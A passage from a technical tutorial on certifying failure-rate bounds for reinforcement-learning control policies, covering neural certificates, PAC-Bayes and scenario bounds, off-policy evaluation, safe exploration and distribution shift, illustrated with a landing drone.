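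The finite model with two regions gave 0.027% for the same drone, almost 30 times as much.

### Training a network to be the certificate

For a neural policy and realistic equations of motion, guessing a formula such as $8^x$ is hopeless. Žikelić and colleagues instead train a second neural network to be the function $V$. A learning program and a checking program take turns:

1. Train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
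2. Train the certificate network. At sampled states, the learning program penalises every violation of the three conditions and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.
3. Cover the state space with a grid and check the conditions on every cell.
4. If a cell fails, either split it and check again or return it to the learning program as a counterexample.
5. Repeat until every cell passes.

The grid check has to cover all the states between the grid points. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Suppose the true state is at most $\tau$ away from the centre of its cell. The policy's action then differs by at most $L_\pi \tau$ from the action at the centre, the next state by at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$, and the value of $V$ there by at most $K\tau$, where

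$$K = L_V L_f (1 + L_\pi).$$

$L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the equations of motion and the policy. If the average value of $V$ one step after starting from the cell's centre is more than $K\tau$ below the lowest $V$ in the cell, then $V$ falls on average from every state in the cell.

Nobody can integrate a neural network exactly over all gusts, so the checking program bounds the average instead. It divides the gusts into cells also, takes an upper limit for $V$ in each, and weights it by the probability of that cell. This works only if the gusts are bounded. If the wind is Gaussian, an engineer can cut off the extremes and add their probability to the failure bound. If a gust exceeds the cutoff once in a million steps, this adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the bound for each landing.

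A counterexample may mean that the certificate is poor or that the policy is unsafe there, so the learning program usually adjusts both networks. The guarantee then applies to the adjusted policy, not the original. To certify an existing network, a team has to hold its weights fixed. The method allows this, but a certificate is then harder to find. If the loop runs out of time without finding a certificate, the policy may still be safe.

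Cao and colleagues report such a failure for a predator–prey model with random disturbances, where the loop found no certificate under any of the conditions they tried. For the same model, a search over polynomials of degree 12 proved a 90% probability of success in about six seconds. They had limited the loop to very small networks and ten rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger networks. But the older polynomial search is worth trying when the equations are polynomials.

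### Why small failure rates are hard to prove

The certificate has to rise from 1 at the start to $1/\varepsilon$ in the unsafe states. If the start and the unsafe states are 2 metres apart, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires an average slope of about 500 per metre, and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 requires about 500,000 per metre. The constant $K$ grows in proportion, so the grid cells have to be 1,000 times narrower to keep the same margin. With two state variables, the grid then needs a million times as many cells.

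Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training a network $U$ to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The conditions become $U \le 0$ at the start, $U \ge \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in unsafe states, and elsewhere

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{U(x_{t+1})} \mid x_t = x\big] \le U(x) - \eta.$$

Over the same 2 metres, $U$ must rise by 6.9 for a bound of 1 in 1,000 and by 13.8 for one in a million, so the slope doubles instead of growing a thousandfold. In the walk, the curve $8^x$ becomes the straight line $2.08x$.

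The exponential inside the average is essential because averaging $U$ itself gives too little weight to the rare steps toward danger. For example, $U(x) = x \ln 10$ falls on average, since the robot usually moves away from danger. If that were the only condition checked, this function would give a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure probability, which is below the true value of 1 in 6,562.

Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. The usual method multiplies the maximum stretch of each layer, which overestimates the constant when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. Weighting each unit by its effect on later layers corrects part of this error, and treating each ReLU as the average of the identity and the absolute value corrects more. For a small network in the paper, the bound falls from 10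 to 4, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

They compared the complete method with their own implementation of the earlier method on four tasks with two state variables. They ran each task with ten random seeds and counted a bound only if at least eight runs finished within 30 minutes.

| Task | Lowest failure bound, earlier method | Lowest failure bound, new method | Average time, new method |
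|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 137 seconds |

The strictest bound they tried was one in a million. Using logarithms alone was enough to reach it on three of the four tasks, though more slowly, while using better Lipschitz constants alone did not reach it on any task.

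The problem quickly became harder with more variables, and the drone has 12. On one task with three variables, the method proved a bound of one in a million in under eight minutes. On another three-variable task, it proved a bound of 1 in 10,000 in about seven minutes but failed to prove one in a million. In preliminary tests with four variables, it proved a bound of 1 in 10,000 within 90 minutes for only 5 of 10 seeds.

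The original policy's training algorithm mattered less. Policies from four other algorithms mostly passed after adjustment, although no single group of settings worked for every task. Longer training tended to make a policy slightly slower to certify.

### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network that resembles a certificate, called a value function. It estimates the total future reward from each state, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, if a policy succeeds with probability 1, its value function can be turned into a certificate that it does.

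Suppose a policy stays at the goal forever once it gets there, earning a reward of 1 at every step from then on and 0 before that. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the goal is 100. The value is $100 \times 0.99^7 \approx 93.2$ seven steps away and about 94.1 six steps away. Subtracting these values from 100 gives 6.8 and 5.9, and the difference keeps falling until it reaches zero at the goal. With randomness, the difference still falls on average, provided the expected time to the goal has an upper limit.

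The tests covered eight tasks, such as reaching one zone without entering another, in a maze of 20 by 20 cells where a move goes sideways a third of the time. Each task had one policy that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The certificate functions passed the check for all eight successful policies and failed it for the other eight, whose success probabilities ranged from 2% to 83%. The model checker PRISM independently confirmed these results.

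This result doesn't yet help with the drone's target because it concerns success with probability 1, which a drone in gusty wind can't achieve. Abate and colleagues also calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations, and left neural networks and continuous states to future work. A trained network would only approximate the values. In the example above, one step toward the goal changes the value by less than 1 on a scale of 100, so errors of 0.5 in opposite directions would be enough to hide this change.

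Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train policies with a value function that, if computed exactly, is a lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting makes this bound very weak for long episodes. If a policy always succeeds after exactly 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. To certify a 99.9% success rate for this policy, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.999995.

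They therefore divide the value by an estimate of how much discounting has shrunk it. They state that the result "is not a certified probability bound" and use it only to guide training. On two simulated robots with 10% noise on their actions, the trained policies succeeded in 94% and 80% of runs. These are measured rates, so a team that wanted a guarantee would still have to test or verify the policies.

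### Continuous time and unknown parameters

The certificates so far check the state only at each control step, but a drone can touch a branch between two steps. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, work with stochastic differential equations, which describe motion and noise at every instant. The average change per step becomes an average rate of change. For one variable with drift $f$ and noise strength $g$, the third condition is

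$$f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac12\, g(x)^2\, V''(x) < 0.$$

The second term accounts for the noise. Where $V$ curves upward, a push toward danger raises $V$ more than an equal push away lowers it. Because the condition contains a second derivative, the certificate network has to be smooth, which excludes ReLU units.

Kong and colleagues also merge training with checking. They penalise the worst violation that could occur anywhere in each grid cell, rather than violations at sampled states. Once the penalty is zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. They proved a 95% probability of success for standard test systems with up to five variables, while an earlier method ran out of memory at three. The five-variable case took about 32 hours. Training a policy and a certificate together for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft took almost 23 hours. That policy succeeded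 in every simulated run, but the proven failure bound was 5%, 50 times the drone's target.

All these proofs assume that the engineer knows the probabilities in the model. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) allow some of these probabilities to depend on unknown parameters within a given range. They treat each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate has to work for every value in the range. Their programs, which they tested on random walks, handle systems described by polynomials.

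In the walk toward danger, let $q$ be the unknown probability of a step in the wrong direction. The function $8^x$ falls on average for every $q$ below $1/9$, so its bound of 1 in 4,096 still holds if the true value is 0.11 instead of 0.10. The function $9^x$ gives a tighter bound of 1 in 6,561, but any increase in $q$ above 0.10 invalidates it. The function $4^x$ works for any $q$ below 0.2, but gives a looser bound of 1 in 256.

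### Trained and verified certificates

A trained certificate network does not bound the failure rate if the conditions fail in even a few unchecked states. Such failures are easy to miss because the network's value is usually low at the start, high near danger, and decreasing along every simulated run.

Suppose a draught at position 3 of the walk always pushes the robot into the danger. The function $8^x$ still meets the conditions at every other position. Only about 1 in 729 runs reach position 3, so a check of the states that appear in 100 simulated runs would probably find no violation. But every run that reaches position 3 now fails, so the true failure rate is also about 1 in 729, more than five times the claimed bound.

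Kong and colleagues checked for such gaps in certificate networks after ordinary training by testing the conditions on large random samples of states. In every case study, at least one sampled state violated a condition until they adjusted the network's last layer. Even a certificate that meets the conditions at every sampled state has a weaker guarantee, which the section on training and logged data discusses. Žikelić and colleagues (2023) mention a method that learns a policy and a safety function together without the equations of motion. The method never verifies the function, so it gives no guarantee about the probability of safety.

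A reviewer should therefore ask which program checked the conditions, over which states, and with which model of the noise. The final weights of both networks must also match the weights that were checked, since any later training changes the functions the proof covers.

### A published guarantee that did not hold

Even a complete check is worthless if the theorem behind it is wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contained a theorem about systems in continuous time. It uses a function $h$ that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and requires the controller to ensure that

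$$\text{average rate of change of } h(x) \ge -h(x).$$

The theorem stated that the system then stays in the safe region forever with probability 1.

This is correct without noise, because the closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never arrives. The argument fails when there is noise. Suppose a drone drifts at random beside a long wall, with no tendency to move toward or away from it, and $h$ is its distance from the wall. The average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which satisfies the condition all the way to the wall. But such a drift eventually crosses any line with probability 1, so the drone is certain to hit the wall.

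*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, a letter by So, Clark and Fan (2023), refutes the claim with a counterexample and explains the flaw in the proof. Clark had written the original paper, which used the same proof technique for a second kind of function that grows without limit toward the edge. For that kind, the letter gives a different proof that safety with probability 1 does hold, and derives from it a corrected condition for the first kind. Whether a system can have such a guarantee depends on how fast the controller's push grows relative to the noise as the system nears the edge. The letter also discusses the role of unbounded controls, which no real rotor can supply.

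A program that checked the original condition on every grid cell would have missed the error, because the condition held and the error was in the step from the condition to safety. One way to catch such errors is to apply a new theorem to a system whose failure probability is already known, such as the random drift or the walk. Simulation is another. In a million simulated walks, about 152 should fail, and the certificate $8^x$ bounds the average at 244. A count of 400 would mean that the theorem, the model or the program contains a mistake.

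## Getting a bound from training data or logged data

By the end of training, a team has records of millions of practice landings, and often the flight logs of an older policy. The team could try to estimate the failure rate from these data without collecting more.

### Why the training failure rate is too low

Training favours policies that happen to do well on the training data, so the final policy's record on that data overstates how well it will do on new data, just as the record of the best of several tested policies does. Suppose the drone's engineers train in a simulator that replays 100 recorded winds, and that training amounts to trying 1,000 candidate policies and keeping the best. Suppose also that every candidate fails in 5% of landings, but different candidates fail in different winds. About six of them will still land safely in all 100 winds, and the zero-failure formula would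 give a bound of 3% for the one the team keeps, which is below its true failure rate of 5%.

The Bonferroni correction handles this if the team can count its candidates. For 1,000 candidates, the team divides $\delta$ by 1,000, and the bound after 100 clean landings is 9.4%. The correction is impractical for a neural network because every possible setting of the weights counts as a candidate. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000}$ settings. To correct for all of them and still bring the bound down to the drone's target, the team would need about 222 million recorded winds without a failure.

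The training record also mixes many policies. The network made each practice landing with the weights it had at that point in training, usually with random exploration added, so the recorded failure rate may not apply to the final network.

Training with a penalty for crashes, or under a constraint that limits them, does not by itself bound the failure rate. Such methods often use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. The training algorithm can only estimate that cost from its own episodes. If the drone crashes in 0.3% of landings, three times the target, a batch of 1,000 practice landings still has a 5% chance of containing no crash, and such a batch would not lead the algorithm to correct the policy.

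Theorems about these methods rarely bound the trained policy's failure rate. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, note that most existing guarantees for constrained problems hold only after the policy has converged, or only on average. In the tests by GS and colleagues, four of the six policies trained with a safety penalty failed to meet the 5% limit. The penalty may well produce a safer policy, but the team still has to bound that policy's failure rate in some other way.

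### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of candidates with a measure of how far training moved the policy. It works with probability distributions over policies:

1. Before looking at the training environments, choose a prior $P_0$, for example a bell curve around each weight of the network.
2. Train on $N$ environments drawn independently from the operating conditions, and end with a posterior $P$, another distribution over policies.
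3. To act, draw a policy at random from $P$.

Let $\hat p_P$ be the failure rate on the training environments, averaged over policies drawn from $P$, and $p_P$ the same average under the operating conditions. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, carried the following inequality over from supervised learning to control policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments,

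$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_P \,\|\, p_P) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

The left side measures the gap between two failure rates:

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move further apart. The bound on $p_P$ is the largest rate that satisfies the inequality.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far learning has moved the posterior $P$ from the prior $P_0$, and a larger divergence loosens the bound. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over $M$ policies and the posterior picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, much as in the Bonferroni correction. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, moving the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds 0.5. A divergence of 10 therefore corresponds to moving 20 weights by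 one standard deviation, or 2,000 weights by a tenth of one. The logarithm that follows accounts for the confidence level. Both terms are divided by $N$, so their effect shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Suppose the drone's team trains on 1,000 environments, sees 5% failures, and ends with a divergence of 10. For $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is

$$\frac{10 + 7.14}{1{,}000} = 0.0171,$$

and the largest compatible failure rate is about 10%. Had the team observed the same 50 failures in 1,000 fresh test landings, the bound would have been about 6.3%. A simpler version of the inequality,

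$$p_P \le \hat p_P + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

gives 14.3%. Majumdar and colleagues use the simple version as the training objective, so that the optimiser pays for every move away from the prior, and then compute the final bound from the tighter one.

The prior must be fixed before anyone sees the training environments, or the bound is invalid. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. $N$ is the number of environments, not episodes, so flying in each recorded wind 100 times does not increase it.

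The guarantee covers the average failure rate of policies drawn at random, but a team may want to freeze one network. If the average is 0.1%, one draw in ten could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. Majumdar and colleagues list deterministic policies as future work because safety-critical applications may need them.

### The bounds on real tasks

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle steering between obstacles and on a robot arm grasping unfamiliar objects. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) obtained better priors by first imitating human demonstrations. They then adjusted the resulting distribution by trial and error in fresh environments, so the prior stayed independent of the data used in the bound. All the bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

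| Task | Training environments | Bound on failure rate | Measured on new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, choice of 50 policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Vehicle, choice of 50 policies | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Vehicle, choice of 50 policies | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Indoor navigation by camera | 1,000 | 25.9% | 20.1% |

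Every measured rate is below its bound. Using more environments barely lowered the vehicle's failure rate, but it brought the bound close to the true rate. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a richer set of policies, letting the vehicle's controller vary continuously in ten parameters. With 100 environments, this lowered the failure rate to 7.5% but loosened the bound to 22.4%.

Hardware tests provide weaker evidence. A small drone with a bound of 11.4% failed on two of 20 unseen obstacle courses, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 28%. The 1,000 training environments were simulated, so the bound strictly covers only the simulator. The arm that grasped mugs failed once in 75 real attempts. On an easy version of a box-pushing task, the bound was 11.2%, and the real arm failed in 20%, 13% and 7% of trials in three sets of 15. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect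 depth images and slight differences in dynamics explain the result. Chance could also explain it, because the arm failed six times in the 45 trials, and a failure rate equal to the bound would produce five failures on average.

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a tutorial, lists several later projects that use PAC-Bayes bounds for certification or as a training objective. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes one that combined the bounds with reinforcement learning. Its developers trained a walking robot in simulation with a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. Then, in a laboratory, they fine-tuned a distribution over the robot's learned skills and used PAC-Bayes to certify how well that distribution would generalize to new rooms.

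### Would a test set have done better?

An alternative is to hold back a test set. On the grasping task, the trained policy failed on 180 of 1,000 objects it had never seen. From this count, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 21% at 99% confidence, compared with the 29.4% that PAC-Bayes gives from 2,000 training objects.

With little data, PAC-Bayes can give a tighter bound than held-out testing. If the vehicle's designers had held back 50 of their 100 environments and seen four failures in them, about the expected number, the bound would have been 21.5%. PAC-Bayes gave 17.8% and left all 100 environments available for training. It did well here because the divergence for a choice among 50 policies is at most 3.9.

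The drone's target is far beyond this range. With a divergence of 10 and no failures in training, reaching 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 18,600 training environments. A test campaign takes 2,995 landings without a failure, and its bound applies to the exact network the team will deploy. PAC-Bayes makes sense when new environments are too scarce to set any aside for testing. Its penalty can also improve the policy. On the grasping task, the network trained with the penalty succeeded on 82% of new objects, while an identical network trained without it succeeded on 78%.

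### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation bounds the risk of a design that someone fitted to sampled cases. The engineer chooses $d$ adjustable numbers so that a condition holds in $N$ independently sampled scenarios, such as $N$ landings, and may drop $k$ scenarios that are too hard to satisfy. The problem has to be convex, which means roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Then the probability that the design violates the condition in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new scenarios is at most $\delta$, provided that

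$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

With one parameter and no dropped scenarios, this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$, the zero-failure test. Each further parameter raises the required $N$ exactly as much as one observed failure does in a test campaign. At the drone's target and 95% confidence, a design with two parameters needs 4,742 landings, one with 11 needs 16,959, and one with 1,000 needs about 1.05 million. Dropping a scenario raises the required $N$ more than observing a failure does, because the engineer chooses which scenario to drop. With two parameters, dropping one landing raises the requirement from 4,742 to about 7,220.

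A deep network meets neither condition, since its training problem is not convex and it has far too many parameters. Researchers therefore apply the inequality to something simpler that they fit after training, such as a certificate function with few parameters. Singh and Easwaran did this in 2024 for policies controlling systems whose equations of motion are unknown. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) extended the approach to policies that see only images. Prashant and Easwaran trained a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and fitted two linear certificate functions to those numbers, one strict and one lenient. The two functions give a lower and an upper value for the probability of a safety violation.

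The safety of the states between the two certificates is in doubt. Prashant and Easwaran continued training from start states likely to lead to these states, and compared this with the same amount of additional ordinary training. They calculated the ranges from 1,000 sampled runs with $\delta = 0.001$.

| Range for the violation probability | Cart-pole | Four-legged "Ant" robot |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 21–48% | 11–41% |
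| After more ordinary training | 21–43% | 20–45% |
| After targeted training | 10–15% | 9–18% |

Targeted training narrowed the ranges considerably, but the best upper value is still 150 times the drone's target. The ranges also rest on a shortened formula. In the longer paper, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, it reads

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k + d - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+d-1)\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right).$$

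With one parameter and no violations, the shortened formula gives a bound of zero after a single run. With two parameters and no violations, it gives about $3.4/N$ at 95% confidence, while the full inequality gives about $4.7/N$. The shortened formula also has no term for the choice of which runs to drop. Anyone who uses the method should calculate the bound from the full inequality.

### What a certificate checked on samples can prove

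The certificates in the previous section needed a check of every state. Sampling weakens the conclusion, but it doesn't destroy it. Take the walk toward danger with its certificate $8^x$, which bounds the failure rate at 1 in 4,096 if its conditions hold everywhere. Suppose the engineer samples 2,995 runs and finds that the conditions hold at every state in them. With 95% confidence, at most 1 run in 1,000 meets a state where they fail. A run can then fail in only two ways: by meeting such a state, or by reaching the danger without meeting one. The total is

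$$p \le 0.001 + \frac{1}{4{,}096} \approx 0.12\%.$$

The bound applies to whatever unit was sampled. If the engineer had checked 2,995 single states instead of whole runs, the 1 in 1,000 bound would apply to each step, not to each run.

But if none of the 2,995 runs ended in failure, counting them gives a bound of 0.1%, slightly lower than the certificate's. So for bounding the overall failure rate of a fixed policy, a certificate checked only on sampled runs adds nothing to a test campaign of the same size. The certificate does mark out a region of states in which the policy has behaved safely. This region can be used to direct further training, as in the experiments of Prashant and Easwaran, or to warn an operator when the drone leaves it.

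### Bounding a new policy from the logs of an old one

Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 landings with an old policy, and the team wants to bound the failure rate of a new one before it flies. Off-policy evaluation reweights the logged landings so that they represent landings under the new policy. This is importance sampling again, with the old policy in place of the sampler.

The probability of a particular landing is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, the weight of a logged landing is

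$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $w$ times the failure indicator then equals the new policy's failure rate on average, with no model of the wind.

To get a bound from logged data, the old policy must have chosen its actions at random, with a positive probability for every action the new policy might take, and the logs must contain those probabilities. If a drone always takes its most likely action, its logs contain no evidence about the alternatives. The team must also choose the new policy without using the same logs, or correct for having used them.

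The product is the main obstacle. If the new policy is only 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight after 200 steps is

$$1.1^{200} \approx 190{,}000{,}000.$$

One failed landing with this weight would outweigh all the others. To see how fast the weights spread, suppose the old policy chooses between two thrust commands with equal probability at every step, and the new policy favours one of them. The average squared weight shows roughly how much less useful the spread makes the data.

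| New policy's choice | Average squared weight after 200 steps | What 100,000 logged landings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 7.3 | about 13,700 |
| 60% / 40% | 2,550 | about 39 |
| 75% / 25% | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | practically nothing |

Even the mildest of these changes makes a bound of 1 in 1,000 impractical. The inequality given for weighted results in the section on rare events contains a term proportional to the largest possible weight, which is the 190 million calculated above. Meeting the drone's target with that inequality would take more than 1.6 trillion logged landings, even if none of them failed.

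In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with large weights by capping the weighted returns before averaging them. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on performance remains valid. To bound a failure rate this way, we compute a lower bound on the share of successful landings and subtract it from 1. Capping limits the effect of the largest weights, but every successful landing now adds noise to the estimate. In the 55/45 example, confirming a success rate of 99.9% would take roughly 17 million logged landings, even for a drone that never fails.

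Some later methods reduce the noise further by estimating how often each policy visits each state instead of multiplying ratios over all steps. An error in that estimate biases the result, so the bound holds only if the team can also bound the error.

Off-policy evaluation is much more useful when the new policy differs from the old one in only a few decisions. If they differ only in the last five steps before touchdown, ratios of 1.1 multiply to just 1.6. If the new policy changes behaviour throughout the landing, logs can help to reject a poor candidate but are unlikely to be enough to certify a good one.

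### Guarantees that cover the learning period

The bounds so far apply to a policy after training. If the drone learns on real hardware, crashes during training count too. Safe-exploration algorithms provide a guarantee for that period, but they need prior knowledge, as explained in the section on certainty. This knowledge typically takes the form of limits on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next.

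Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeMDP for a rover on unknown terrain. Each state has an unknown safety value, which the rover can measure with some noise and which must never be below a limit $h$. The rover starts in a small area known to be safe and then repeats these steps:

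1. Calculate a confidence interval for the safety value of each state from the measurements so far.
2. Mark a state as safe if the lower end of a nearby interval, minus the largest possible change over the distance between them, is still at least $h$.
3. Keep only the states that the rover can reach, and return from, without leaving the safe states.
4. Travel to the most uncertain of these states that might enlarge the safe area, and measure there.

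For example, suppose the limit is 3 and safety changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the rover's interval for its current position runs from 4 to 6, everything within 2 metres is safe, because even a value of 4 can fall only to 3 over that distance.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe state during learning and eventually explores the whole safely reachable area up to a chosen accuracy. The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole learning period rather than to each episode. The theorem assumes finitely many states, known and deterministic movements, a safe starting area, bounded measurement noise, and a known limit on how irregular the safety function is.

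In a simulation with real terrain data from Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting a slope that was too steep. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early on. But for $\delta = 0.05$ and 525 measurements, the theorem requires confidence intervals more than 300 times as wide as those used in these runs, and with such wide intervals the rover would hardly have moved. The experiment is evidence that the method works in practice, but the proven $\delta$ does not apply to it.

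Murali and colleagues address the computing cost in an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP. SafeMDP's statistical model becomes slower with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP instead averages nearby measurements, which takes the same time at every step, and allows an error of

$$L\lambda + \text{a noise term that shrinks with more data},$$

where $L$ is the maximum change in safety per unit of distance and $\lambda$ is the radius of the average. The theorem again promises no violation at any time with probability at least $1-\delta$, and this includes the later phase in which the rover pursues reward. On a patch of Martian terrain where a sixth of the cells were unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation. An older algorithm took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once.

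One algorithm had one violation and the other had none, which is too little evidence to rank them. The guarantee also depends on $L$ being correct. Murali and colleagues kept the value of 0.08 from their artificial test grids, so the theorem applies to the Mars run only if the tangent of the slope never differs by more than 0.08 between neighbouring cells. A cliff edge would violate this assumption, and the rover could not discover this safely.

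Neither algorithm fits the drone, because its states are continuous and its movements are random and partly unknown. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, is designed for such systems. It starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator, and trains a second policy to improve on it. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy takes control. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training.

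That is a limit on expected discounted cost, which differs from the failure rate. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.99. A crash at step 200 then adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a drone that crashes only at touchdown, at step 200, could crash in 0.75% of landings and stay within the budget. To limit the crash rate to 1 in 1,000, the engineer would have to reduce the budget to about 0.00013.

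The proof also assumes that the learned model's error estimates are reliable. In practice, SOOPER bases them on how much several neural networks disagree, which doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the measured cost limit throughout training in all five repetitions.

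## Keeping the bound valid in deployment

Every bound so far applies to the test flights, simulator or equations that the team derived it from. In use, the drone may face stronger winds, have a worn rotor or encounter an unfamiliar pad, and an update may change its network. Such changes can matter a great deal, as sensor noise did in GS and colleagues' tests.

### How much a shift can add

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. Its size can be expressed as a total variation distance. If $P$ gives the probability of each event in testing and $Q$ in use, the distance is the largest disagreement about any event $A$:

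$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Failure is one of these events, so its probability cannot differ by more than the distance:

$$p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d(P,Q).$$

If testing showed that the drone's failure rate is at most 0.001 and the distance is 0.005, the failure rate in use is at most 0.006. A shift that alters only one event in 200 can therefore raise the bound to six times the target.

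The real increase is usually smaller, because 0.006 is reached only if the drone crashes in all of the added conditions. For the drone that fails once in 10,000 landings in calm air and once in 20 in gusts, a rise in the share of gusty landings from 1% to 1.5% is a distance of 0.005, but it raises the failure rate only from 0.06% to 0.085%. This drone misses its target once gusts make up more than 1.8% of landings. In general, if the failure probability lies between $a$ and $b$ under all conditions, the increase is at most $d\,(b-a)$.

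The distance can also be large when the change looks trivial. Suppose each landing involves 200 independent, normally distributed gusts, and the average gust is 0.01 standard deviations stronger in deployment than in testing. A pilot would not notice the difference, but the distance between the two distributions of whole landings is about 0.056, which raises the bound on the failure rate to 5.7%. Small errors at each step accumulate over an episode, so a guarantee based on a simulator can be useless even if the simulator models every gust almost correctly.

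### An allowance for the shift

Vincent and colleagues build the allowance into the binomial bound. They assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$. For pass-or-fail results, their shift-tolerant bound is the ordinary upper confidence bound plus this allowance:

$$U_\alpha = U + \alpha.$$

To meet the drone's target with $\alpha = 0.0005$, the team has to show a simulated failure rate of at most 0.0005, which takes 5,990 failure-free simulated landings instead of 2,995. With $\alpha = 0.001$ or more, no number of simulated landings is enough.

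Without an allowance for a higher failure rate in deployment, the true confidence can be far below the stated level. A drone that fails in 0.02% of simulated landings and 0.12% of real ones misses the target, but it has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 simulated landings without a failure. Vincent and colleagues tested the corrected bound on a simulated four-legged robot by varying the spread of its starting states, with allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The bound held at the stated confidence level whenever the true increase in the failure rate stayed within the allowance.

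They concede that choosing the allowance $\alpha$ "may be challenging". Using real flights to show that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than 0.0005 would take thousands of landings, and those would bound the real failure rate directly. The allowance has to come from other knowledge, such as measured limits on sensor error combined with a proof of how much that error can change the failure rate.

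When only the mix of conditions changes, the team does not need to use the distance. If it has shown a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each of four wind ranges, any mixture of those ranges also meets that target, including the mix in a windier season. Conditions within each range still have to resemble those in the tests, and the bound does not cover winds outside the four ranges.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

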